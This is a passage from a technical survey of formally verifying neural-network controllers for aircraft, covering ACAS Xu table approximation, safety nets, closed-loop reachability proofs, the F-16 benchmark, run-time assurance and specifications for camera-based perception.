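Irfan and colleagues measured this agreement for ACAS sXu. They trained 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, on the early table. Together the networks take up 792 kB, about 1/2,600 of the table's size. They give the same advice as the table in 94.4% of its states and differ in the other nearly seven million.

That comparison covers only the states listed in the table. To examine the space between them, Irfan and colleagues used a form of local robustness, which means that no change to an input up to a stated size alters the network's answer. Katz and colleagues had checked local robustness at only five points of one ACAS Xu network, and the slowest check took four hours. The table for each sXu network has more than 810,000 points, so checking each one separately would have taken too long.

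Irfan and colleagues grouped neighbouring points with the same advice in the table into boxes and used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network gave that advice everywhere inside each box. If Marabou found a counterexample, their program cut the box into four pieces and tried again, down to pieces that measured 5% of the full range in each direction. This gave the share of each box's volume in which the network provably agrees with the table.

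The test covered a random sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all, for 45 of the networks. A constant could replace the other five, because their part of the table always gives "clear of conflict". Most boxes took seconds, but the last three needed 96 processor threads. The median network agreed with the table in 99.66% of the tested volume, and 41 of the 45 exceeded 95%. The worst reached 67%, and every network had counterexamples.

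The figures of 99.66% and 94.4% are not directly comparable, because one is a share of volume and the other a share of table points. Irfan and colleagues also deliberately left the strips between areas with different advice out of the boxes, because the table doesn't determine exactly where the advice should change between two neighbouring points. A smooth approximation of a table is most likely to go wrong in these strips. The results are good evidence that the networks rarely give odd advice in the middle of a uniform area, but they do not show that the networks can replace the table. Irfan and colleagues conclude that robustness checks alone cannot guarantee safety.

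### Safety nets: storing the network's mistakes

If a network agrees with the table almost everywhere, engineers can keep the network and store the exceptions in a second, smaller table, a combination called a safety net. The system first looks up the current state in the smaller table. If the state is there, the system gives the stored advice, and otherwise it runs the network. The quality of the network then affects only the memory required, because a worse network has more exceptions to store.

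Damour and others introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's group divided the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. They considered only τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network could give only advice consistent with the table. They began with DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, and passed the undecided boxes to Reluplex and a similar program called Planet. Every box without a proof went into the table of exceptions. Storing an undecided box uses some memory, but the stored advice is still correct.

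The two best networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time, and the exceptions took up 162 kB and 39 kB. Christensen and colleagues give the networks' sizes as 122 MB and 218 MB, which look far too high. The smaller network has 50 neurons per layer, like the prototype ACAS Xu networks, and all 45 of those fit into 3 MB. The correct unit may be kilobytes.

Christensen and colleagues, mainly at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified, open-source research versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. HCAS has 40 networks, each with only three inputs because both aircraft's speeds are fixed at 200 feet per second. VCAS advises on climbing and descending and has nine networks with four inputs each. The team trained many designs, kept the best, ran each network on every grid point of its table, and stored the points where the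 network's advice differed from the table's.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement of the networks with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

This check needs no verifier, because a computer can test every grid point, and testing every input in a finite set proves the result for that set. Christensen and colleagues argue that the check also meets several of the objectives that EASA has proposed for machine learning.

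Unlike a proof over boxes, this guarantee doesn't cover the values between grid points. The DLR system avoids the problem by first rounding each measurement to the nearest grid point, so the network only receives inputs that the team has tested. Rounding makes those inputs less precise. The HCAS grid has a step of 9 degrees for directions, so rounding can shift an intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 1,650 feet to one side at a distance of 21,000 feet. The original tables instead interpolate between neighbouring scores, so even a system that matches the table at every grid point may give different advice between them. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous range to future work.

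The memory savings are also less impressive than they seem. Christensen and colleagues report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS Xu table, and the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller than that. The DLR system discards the scores and keeps only the best advice, so an ordinary list with one byte of advice for each grid point would behave identically. This list would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS, less than half the space its safety net needs, and about 35 MiB for VCAS, less than a sixth. A more compact way of storing the exceptions, which Christensen and colleagues propose but have not built, would reduce the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB.

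Safety nets could be more useful for the complete system, where a plain list would be enormous. The standard allows speeds from 0 to 600 knots for both aircraft, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. They expect a safety net for a grid that size to be considerably larger than theirs. Its size would depend on how often a network makes errors in reproducing the much more complicated table, which can't be predicted from their experiments with fixed speeds.

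## Proving that a whole flight stays safe, from ACAS Xu to the F-16

Even a network that matched its table at every point would be only as safe as the table. The ten ACAS Xu properties of Katz and colleagues are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single evaluation of the network. A closed-loop property concerns the vehicle's motion over time while the network steers it, for example that two aircraft at the same altitude never come within 500 feet of each other.

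An invented encounter illustrates the difference. Two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other from 12,000 feet apart, each at 600 feet per second, so they will meet in ten seconds. The network in one of them alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Each answer is acceptable by itself, since turning either way leads away from a head-on collision, and the network never gives "clear of conflict". But each right turn cancels the 3-degree heading change from the left turn before it, so after ten seconds the aircraft is only about 160 feet to the side of its original line, well inside the 500-foot limit. Ten seconds of strong left would have kept the two more than 1,500 feet apart. An open-loop ban on reversals would catch this fault, but it would also forbid a sensible reversal when the intruder changes course.

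### Following the aircraft forward in time

Forward reachability computes all the states an aircraft could reach from a given set of starting states. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied it to early versions of VCAS and HCAS, the simplified research systems for vertical and horizontal advice. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used the verifier ReluVal to find all the advice the network could give within each cell.

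The calculation begins with all cells in which an encounter can start. For each cell and each possible piece of advice, the program computes a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. It marks all cells that overlap this region as reachable and repeats the step from those cells. If no near collision becomes reachable and the set of reachable cells stops changing, the system is safe for all later time too, because further steps would reproduce the same set.

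The reachable cells include some states that the aircraft can't reach. The program counts a whole cell as reachable even if the region only touches its corner, and it assumes that any advice possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and a near collision among the reachable cells may not be possible in flight.

For VCAS, the verifier took 5.5 hours of processor time to cover 653,600 cells. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot follows each instruction to climb or descend with exactly the expected acceleration. It guarantees a vertical distance of at least 390 feet when the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, and anything below 100 feet would count as a near collision. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened the range of accelerations. The proof still guaranteed 101 feet with deviations of up to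 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6.

Verifying HCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and the proof was more fragile. The aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder flew in a straight line at 185. The proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation when turns were exact, but it failed once the turn rates could deviate slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. The model behind the table allows much larger deviations, with the intruder turning at up to 1 degree per second.

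In two further experiments, the network could alternate its advice as it did in the invented encounter. When the VCAS pilot could react up to three seconds late, near collisions became reachable, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. Adding a simple rule outside the network to block a second reversal restored the proof. In HCAS, with position errors of up to 5%, the network could give both "strong left" and "strong right" in many cells, whatever the previous advice, and the proof failed. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising or blocking reversals here too, but report no proof with that change. They also found no proof for two aircraft of equal speed. In general, their method can't guarantee safety against an intruder that manoeuvres at least as well as the protected aircraft, because such an intruder could chase it.

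### Working back from the collision

Backward reachability starts from the collisions and asks how they could have come about. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used it on the 45 prototype networks. They describe each aircraft by its position (x, y), its heading θ and a constant speed v:

rate of change of x = v cos θ

rate of change of y = v sin θ

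rate of change of θ = u

The advice sets the turn rate u of the aircraft, while the intruder always flies straight.

Suppose the two aircraft are 400 feet apart and the last advice was "strong left". For a given turn, the aircraft can have been in only one state a second earlier. The program computes these earlier states for a whole set of collisions at once, keeps those in which the network would have advised "strong left", and then goes back another second. If no earlier states remain, no encounter can end in that set of collisions. If the program gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a collision.

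Bak and Tran avoid analysing the network's layers by rounding the positions, speeds and heading to a grid, much as the DLR system does. They then run the network once per grid cell instead of using a verifier. The method works for any type of network, but a proof of safety applies only to the version with rounding. If the analysis finds a collision, replaying the encounter with the original networks shows whether it also happens without rounding. If it doesn't, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

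Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for the full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They divided the possible collisions into 1.27 million sets. Within a minute the program found paths to collisions, and the aircraft also collided on these paths when the original networks controlled it. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but can't get out of the way in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back.

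One collision takes 159 seconds to develop and involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean directly behind the aircraft, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is a likely cause of the collision.

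They also found conditions under which the version with rounding is safe. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a check of 3.7 million sets took 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. At slightly lower speeds, the original networks again allowed a collision, at 964 feet per second. However, the method checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so a strict proof would also have to cover the time between checks. Bak and Tran say that existing methods could do this by enlarging the sets.

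Random simulation rarely finds such collisions. In encounters at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

### Ten encounters and a simplified game

Other researchers have kept the original networks and restricted the encounters. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, a study with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proposed ten closed-loop properties. Each describes two aircraft on a collision course at the same altitude, with the intruder ahead, behind or to one side. Speeds and headings are fixed, but the aircraft's starting position can vary by 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards or backwards.

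Two verifiers based on star sets, NNV and nnenum, reported all ten properties as proved. NNV took an average of 39 hours per encounter and nnenum less than three minutes. NNV is slower partly because it encloses the solutions of the nonlinear equations for the aircraft's motion, whereas nnenum replaces these equations with a linear approximation obtained from simulations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no bound on the error of this approximation, so NNV's results are the stronger evidence. They also note that the ten encounters don't cover all possible situations.

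Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight problems that vary progressively more of the starting conditions. They considered the last one, with all speeds, positions and headings free, out of reach of current verifiers. Random simulations of it produced about 8 collisions per million encounters when the intruder flew straight and about 410 to 600 when it turned at a constant rate. (These rates assume that the figures in their table are percentages, which fits the rate Bak and Tran found.) A constantly circling intruder is not typical traffic, but the difference suggests that proofs for straight-flying intruders leave out many of the dangerous encounters.

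In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) classify the aircraft's states instead of following its motion step by step. They call a state "safeable" if the aircraft can still escape at the next step whatever it does now, and "critical" if it can escape only by acting correctly now. A network that acts correctly in every critical state will avoid all collisions. This reduces the closed-loop property to many open-loop ones, which a solver can check separately. The idea builds on work on the real system, ACAS X. The group became its independent verification team in 2013, according to *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017).

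Genin and colleagues tried the method on a simple game in which an intruder climbs and descends to hit the aircraft. The network had two layers of 16 neurons. They divided the game's states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes, about 12%, and found counterexamples in more than 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly chosen encounters reached a critical cube, so a modest number of simulations could have made the network look much better than it was.

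### Why "safe" and "unsafe" can both be right

These studies cover different networks and different encounters, so results that seem to contradict each other may both be correct. A system can be proved free of collisions in a stated set of encounters and still be proved unsafe by one collision outside that set. The table compares the results for horizontal advice.

| Study | Networks | Aircraft speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
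|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HCAS | 200 | 185 | safe |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | prototype, same altitude | one value per encounter | one value per encounter | safe in ten encounters |
| Bak and Tran | prototype | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | collisions |
| Bak and Tran | prototype with rounding | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | safe at one-second checks |
| Bak and Tran | prototype with rounding | 200 | 185 | safe at one-second checks |

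The last row is the most direct comparison. Bak and Tran ran their method at the two speeds Julian and Kochenderfer had used and also found no collisions. The collisions in Bak and Tran's random simulations at equal altitude mostly involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that never manoeuvres. Noise or a slow pilot therefore can't explain the collisions they found, so the collisions are strong evidence against the prototype. But the same assumptions weaken a proof of safety, because real flights don't meet them. Neither result applies directly to the system in the ACAS Xu standard.

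### The F-16 benchmark

All the ACAS Xu studies above treat an aircraft as a point that can start a turn instantly. A real aircraft has to roll first, loses or gains speed, and can stall or break. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a more realistic test problem based on the F-16 fighter. The four researchers, three of whom worked at AFRL, provided simulation code and pass conditions and invited others to find proofs.

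The model has 16 variables. Thirteen describe the aircraft:

- its airspeed, its angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from above or below) and the corresponding sideways angle
- its roll, pitch and yaw, and how fast each of them is changing
- its position to the north and east, and its altitude
- its engine power, which follows the throttle with a delay

The other three belong to the flight controller, which adds up its past errors in order to correct them.

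The F-16 is slightly unstable by design, because this makes it more agile. Without constant corrections, it would oscillate more and more widely. An inner control loop therefore moves the ailerons, elevator and rudder to produce the upward acceleration and roll rate that the pilot or autopilot commands. An outer loop selects the manoeuvre to fly. The inner loop in the benchmark is simpler than a real one, because Heidlauf and colleagues designed it around a single flight condition instead of adjusting it to speed and altitude.

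The aircraft's equations are also much less smooth than those of a point that moves and turns. The aerodynamic forces come from tables of wind-tunnel measurements, and the program interpolates between the entries. The engine behaves differently above 70% throttle, where the afterburner starts. The air temperature falls with altitude up to about 36,000 feet and then stays roughly constant. Each of these creates corners in the equations, which are awkward for methods that assume smooth curves. A second version of the model therefore replaces the aerodynamic tables with polynomials.

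Heidlauf and colleagues set problems at three levels of difficulty. The easiest involves only airspeed and engine power, and the aircraft passes if it gets within 5% of a target speed in 60 seconds. The middle level has seven variables and covers climbing and descending without roll. The load on the pilot must stay between −2 and 9 g, because forces outside this range can damage the aircraft, and too much positive g can make the pilot faint. In one published simulation, the autopilot fails this test after half a second.

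The hardest level uses all 16 variables and simulates an automatic recovery from a dive. After a short delay, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g until its nose is above the horizon, and then returns control to the pilot. The aircraft passes if its altitude never falls below zero and the other variables stay within the model's valid range. In the standard case, the aircraft starts at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second, banked by 45 degrees, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon. If it continued on that line, it would hit the ground in about seven seconds.

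A proof has to cover a range of such starting conditions. Some versions of the problem let the bank angle vary between 0 and 45 degrees, or let the dive go past the vertical. Others move the centre of gravity by up to 25%, or change the aerodynamic forces and moments by 40% or more to allow for different loads under the wings.

The code checks these conditions only along simulated flights, and Heidlauf and colleagues offer no proof that the recovery always meets them. The number of variables alone makes such a proof difficult. The HCAS proof divided three variables into 74.1 million cells, while dividing 16 variables into only ten intervals each would give 10 quadrillion. Sheikhi and Bak warn that backward reachability with rounding also may not be practical for controllers with more inputs than ACAS Xu.

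The original benchmark has no neural network controllers. The inner loop uses a standard control engineering method, and the outer loop follows fixed rules. A proof of the dive recovery would therefore not cover learned controllers, although researchers could replace either loop with a network and keep the same pass conditions.

Sheikhi and Bak provide one version with a learned part. Their code connects the ACAS Xu prototype networks to the F-16 model, so the aircraft has to bank to follow the advice. They found the bank angle for each turn rate by experiment. Each aircraft has 16 variables, so an encounter between two has 32. But the collision rates they report all come from a simpler model that treats each aircraft as a point that turns, and they present no proof for the F-16 version.

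### Docking and other tasks in the yearly competition

Researchers compare closed-loop verifiers each year in ARCH-COMP, whose neural network category is the counterpart of the competition for open-loop properties. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends the methods of α,β-CROWN to moving systems. Five of the category's twelve tasks concern aircraft or spacecraft, but none involves the F-16.

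| Task | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | speed stays below a limit for 40 seconds | undecided |
| Quadrotor | reaches a set height within 5 seconds | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Attitude control | avoids certain orientations and rotation rates for 3 seconds | proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| VCAS | stays more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds | proved for slow descents, violated for fast ones |
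| Airplane | keeps its angles and sideways drift within limits for 2 seconds | violated |

In the docking task, a network steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another one. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the motion involves only four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The permitted speed falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Simulations suggest that the network obeys this limit, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach could prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the formula for the limit, which is the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The starting conditions probably contribute too. In the most difficult corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. JuliaReach did find a proof when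 the range of starting velocities was halved.

The VCAS violations are less serious than they sound. The test begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation and lasts ten seconds, so an aircraft can fail by passing through the intruder's altitude while the two are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally. Julian and Kochenderfer counted a near collision only once the horizontal separation was gone. The tools also analyzed a simplified task, in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the worst one. They did not cover every possible sequence of choices.

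The quadrotor task has twelve variables. CORA solved it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting set was a hundredth as wide in each direction.

The tasks were the same in 2025, and the tools decided essentially the same ones as before. Some tools became faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. But the controllers are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse larger networks when they don't also have to track the system's motion. Each control step adds some overestimation, which carries into the next.

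### Leaving the network unproved

Run-time assurance is a way to keep an aircraft safe without proving anything about the network. A simple program, the monitor, repeatedly checks the aircraft's state. The network stays in control while the aircraft is in the region of states from which a backup controller could still save it. When the aircraft reaches the edge of that region, the monitor switches control to the backup. Engineers have to prove that the backup keeps the aircraft safe from every state in the region and that the monitor switches in time.

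The main advantage is that this proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. Developers can retrain the network or replace it with one a thousand times larger, and the proof remains valid. The network can also be of a kind that no verifier can handle. The same arrangement already works with human pilots, whose behaviour nobody can prove correct either. The real ground-collision system of the F-16, Auto GCAS, takes over when a crash is imminent, for example because the pilot has fainted in a tight turn. Heidlauf and colleagues report that by the start of 2018 it had saved six aircraft and seven lives. This record is evidence that an automatic backup is useful in service, though not a proof that it always works. (Their benchmark shares no code with the real system.)

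The approach can also rely on very small additions, such as the VCAS rule that blocks a second reversal, which corrected the network's worst recurring error without retraining. The APL results suggest that a monitor might seldom need to act, because about 90% of the random encounters never reached a state where the next action was critical.

Run-time assurance still requires a closed-loop proof, but for the backup controller, which is simpler than the network. For the F-16, engineers would have to know from which combinations of the 16 variables the recovery succeeds. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest triggering the recovery in flight at the boundary of this set, but they leave finding the boundary to others. An approximate boundary has to be conservative, so the backup takes over in some situations that the network would have handled well. This is a serious drawback for a fighter that has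 to fly low and manoeuvre hard.

Engineers can also use a proved boundary to check an existing system before any flight. *Case Study*, on verified collision-avoidance manoeuvres, compared a safety theorem with the advice the real ACAS X gave at the time and found cases where they conflicted.

The backup maneuver of a roll and 5-g pull-up works well for a fighter but not for transports, tankers or bombers, which can't pull up as hard or climb as steeply. The US Air Force has flight-tested alternatives. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes an experimental system with several escape paths instead of one.

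Collisions with other aircraft are harder to guard against than collisions with the ground, because the ground doesn't move. If a faster intruder turns towards the aircraft, there may be no manoeuvre that guarantees an escape, whatever backup controller is used.

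## Stating correctness for networks that take images

The inputs of the collision-avoidance networks are measured quantities, so engineers could write "the intruder is close ahead" as limits on a few numbers. A network that looks for a runway in a camera image takes thousands of brightness values, none of which measures anything about the runway by itself. This makes it hard to state what a verifier should prove. The difficulty comes down to a short argument:

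1. A proof needs a mathematical description of the set of inputs and of the right answer for each of them.
2. The set of all images of a runway has no such description.
3. Therefore nobody can ask a verifier whether a network is right about all images of a runway.

The first premise follows from the definition of a property, x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y. But X can be any set that a formula or computer program defines, however complex the description, as long as the verifier can calculate bounds for it.

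A formula that selected exactly the images of a runway would itself be a perfect runway detector, and nobody has one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and setting limits on each number doesn't single out runways. Most combinations of pixel values are noise (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*), and natural images occupy only a small, complicated part of the space. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications as the reason the safety of camera-guided systems is hard to analyse.

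The conclusion is too strong, however, because engineers can describe how images arise. Suppose a function g computes the image that a camera would take in a state s, where s includes the camera's position and perhaps the light. The property then becomes

s ∈ S ⇒ f(g(s)) ∈ Y(s)

The state includes the runway's true position, so it also determines the correct output. A verifier can therefore prove that a network is correct on every image that g produces from states in S. The proof doesn't show that a real camera would produce the same images. The simplest g takes one photograph and lets every pixel change slightly, which gives pixel-level local robustness. The other choices of g try to match more closely what happens to a camera in flight.

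### Brightness, blur and rotation

Some changes to an image have a simple formula. Let x₀ be a photograph of a runway, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and let b be a number that the program adds to every pixel. The property

−0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.1 ⇒ f(x₀ + b) = "runway"

says that the network still recognises the runway when the image is somewhat darker or brighter. Only one number varies. Blur works in a similar way. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so the blurred image is a linear function of the weights.

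Rotation is harder because each pixel's value follows a curve as the image turns. A pixel may go from black to white and then to grey, for instance. Durand and colleagues build on a method by Batten and others that encloses each curve between straight lines, which a verifier can handle. The program calculates the pixel's value at several angles and fits a line to these values. The curve might still cross the line between two angles, so the program also calculates how fast the value can change and shifts the line far enough to rule out a crossing. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5 at two angles one degree apart and can't change by more than 0.1 per degree, it can't exceed 0.55 between them.

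These proofs concern digital edits of one photograph. They apply to a flight only if the edits resemble the changes that occur in flight, and often the edits don't. A setting sun lengthens shadows and adds glare, but the brightness formula subtracts the same amount from every pixel. Separate proofs for brightness and rotation also don't cover an image that is both darker and rotated.

### Moving the camera through a scanned room

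A photograph doesn't record what the camera would have seen from another position. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that a single image therefore gives no explicit formula for a change of viewpoint. The paper offers a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes. A program can use a scan to compute the image from any nearby camera position. The networks sort objects into 20 classes. In each task, the camera moves along or rotates about one axis, and the network must keep giving the answer it gave at the starting position.

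The movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A rotation that small shifts the view by about 4 millimetres at a distance of one kilometre, and an aircraft's vibration would almost certainly move a camera by more.

These ranges may be small partly because of how the benchmark describes the images. A program finds the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier receives only these limits. These limits allow every image from the movement, but also impossible images in which one pixel has its value from the start and its neighbour has its value from the end. A network could therefore be robust to larger movements than a verifier can prove from these limits.

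The proof also depends on the scan. The verifier takes the pixel limits as given, so it wouldn't detect an object missing from the scan, a change in the lighting or a mistake in the program that computed the images.

### Camera geometry for flat scenes

If the scene is flat, engineers don't need a scan. Two photographs of the same flat surface are related by a formula called a homography, and Durand and colleagues, at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the company Safe Intelligence, use it to verify networks against camera movement. The matrix

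H = K (R − t · nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

converts positions in the first image into positions in the second. K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the rotation and t the displacement of the camera, and n and d are the direction and distance of the surface. The displacement appears only after division by d, so moving the camera by one metre at a distance of 100 metres changes the image as much as moving it by 10 centimetres at 10 metres.

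For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, the pixel at the centre of the new image shows what was previously at a distance of

f · tan ψ

from the centre, where f now stands for the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of one degree shifts the centre by about 17 pixels. At the edge of a white runway marking, a pixel can then change from almost white to almost black. This is why limits on pixel changes are a poor substitute for camera movement: limits wide enough to include the turned image would admit nearly any image.

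Durand and colleagues calculate the curve of each pixel from this formula, enclose it between straight lines as for a plain rotation, and pass the lines to a verifier. They tested the method on a classifier that tells the pilot whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to land or go around. The verifier proved the answer stable for only 16% of the test images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate by one degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds, so even a successful proof covers a very short part of the approach.

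Despite the low percentages, the classifier may be correct on some of the images that the verifier couldn't prove. The straight lines also enclose images that no camera movement produces, and the developers hadn't trained the network for robustness. The result also depends partly on invented pixels, because a turning camera brings into view a strip of the scene that the original photograph doesn't contain, and the program has to fill it. In a test on small images of objects, with turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the verifier proved 34% of the cases when the program filled the strip with black and 42% when it repeated the edge of the image.

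What remains unproved is that the camera and the scene fit the formula. The scene must be flat, nothing may stand in front of it, and engineers must know the distortion of the lens. A runway is close to flat, but the trees and buildings around it aren't. (If the camera only rotates, the scene can have any shape, because the camera still sees everything from the same point.)

Each of these proofs starts from a single photograph. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead builds a mapping from the vehicle's state to the image, with guaranteed bounds. The paper uses this mapping to calculate which states a camera-guided vehicle can reach and so check closed-loop properties. Its examples are standard control problems rather than aircraft.

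### A generative network in place of the camera

Where no formula describes the scene, researchers can train a network to draw it. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks that developers train together. The generator G draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance d to the vehicle and four further numbers z that control the surroundings. The discriminator judges whether an image is real and also estimates the distance, here written D. The property is

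|d − d₀| ≤ ε and z within a small range ⇒ |D(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ δ

where δ is slightly larger than ε. In words, the estimated distance must stay close to the distance that the generator received. The combined network has five inputs, as many as an ACAS Xu network, although it can have up to 68 million parameters.

A proof of this property shows that the generator and discriminator agree. The property can still hold if the generator draws vehicles too large and the discriminator makes the matching mistake. To learn about a real perception network, engineers would have to substitute it for the discriminator. Researchers have done this by joining an aircraft taxiing network to a generator of runway images.

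A second benchmark covers changes that are hard to write as a formula but easy to show in examples. A generator learns the change from data, then takes an image of a handwritten digit and a description of the change, and draws the changed digit. The verifier must prove that a classifier recognises every digit the generator can draw within a given range of changes. This benchmark uses a shear, which slants the digit, but the same method could work for rain or fog if suitable training images exist.

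Using a generative network assumes, without proof, that the generator can produce the images the camera will capture. A generator with five inputs can produce only a five-dimensional family of images, so a real photograph will almost never match one of them exactly. At best it will be close to one, and engineers can allow for the difference by also letting each pixel of the generated image vary a little. Because the set of all real images has no mathematical description, engineers can only estimate how large the difference can become by comparing generated images with photographs. The generator may also produce images that no camera would capture, and a counterexample among these could make a good network look faulty.

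### Errors that a controller can tolerate

A landing system doesn't need a perfect estimate of its position, only one that is good enough to land safely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, turn this into a specification. A perception contract M gives, for each true state s, the set M(s) of estimates that the perception system may return. For example, it might allow the estimated sideways position to be wrong by 10 metres at a distance of one kilometre but by only one metre near the runway. The contract has to meet two conditions:

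- Conformance: for every state s and every environment e in the stated range, the estimate lies in M(s).
- Correctness: the aircraft meets its safety requirement as long as every estimate lies in M(s).

If correctness and conformance both hold, the aircraft is safe. Only conformance involves the images and the difficulty they bring, so engineers can prove correctness with the reachability methods used for collision avoidance.

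Li, Yang and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that descends to a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from them. The researchers considered this perception system far too complex for a verifier, so they fitted a contract to about 40,000 sampled estimates. They then proved correctness for a range of starting positions and lighting conditions, but only 92.4% of the samples conformed to the contract.

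The theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical formula, the researchers can limit the sampling error to about one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. Strictly, the formula applies to a contract fixed before the sampling, and they fitted theirs to the samples. A more precise figure also doesn't remove the estimates that break the contract. In 30 further simulated flights, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed, which leaves around 14 violations per flight. All 30 flights met the safety requirement, although one left the region predicted in the proof. These test results are encouraging, but the proof doesn't apply to the flights because its premise was false.

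More recent work still checks conformance by sampling. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses contracts during operation to work out which states could have produced the current estimate, and its system then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. This makes the controller more cautious, but the contract is still based on recorded data. It might be possible to prove conformance by calculating guaranteed limits on the camera's position from the image, and *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) mentions a recent method of this kind.

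### Named concepts and a richer property language

Engineers might prefer to state properties in the terms that pilots use, for instance that the network never answers "no runway" when the image shows runway markings. Limits on pixels can't express "shows runway markings". The hidden neurons of the network might, if some weighted sum c of their values is high for images with markings and low for images without them. The property would then be

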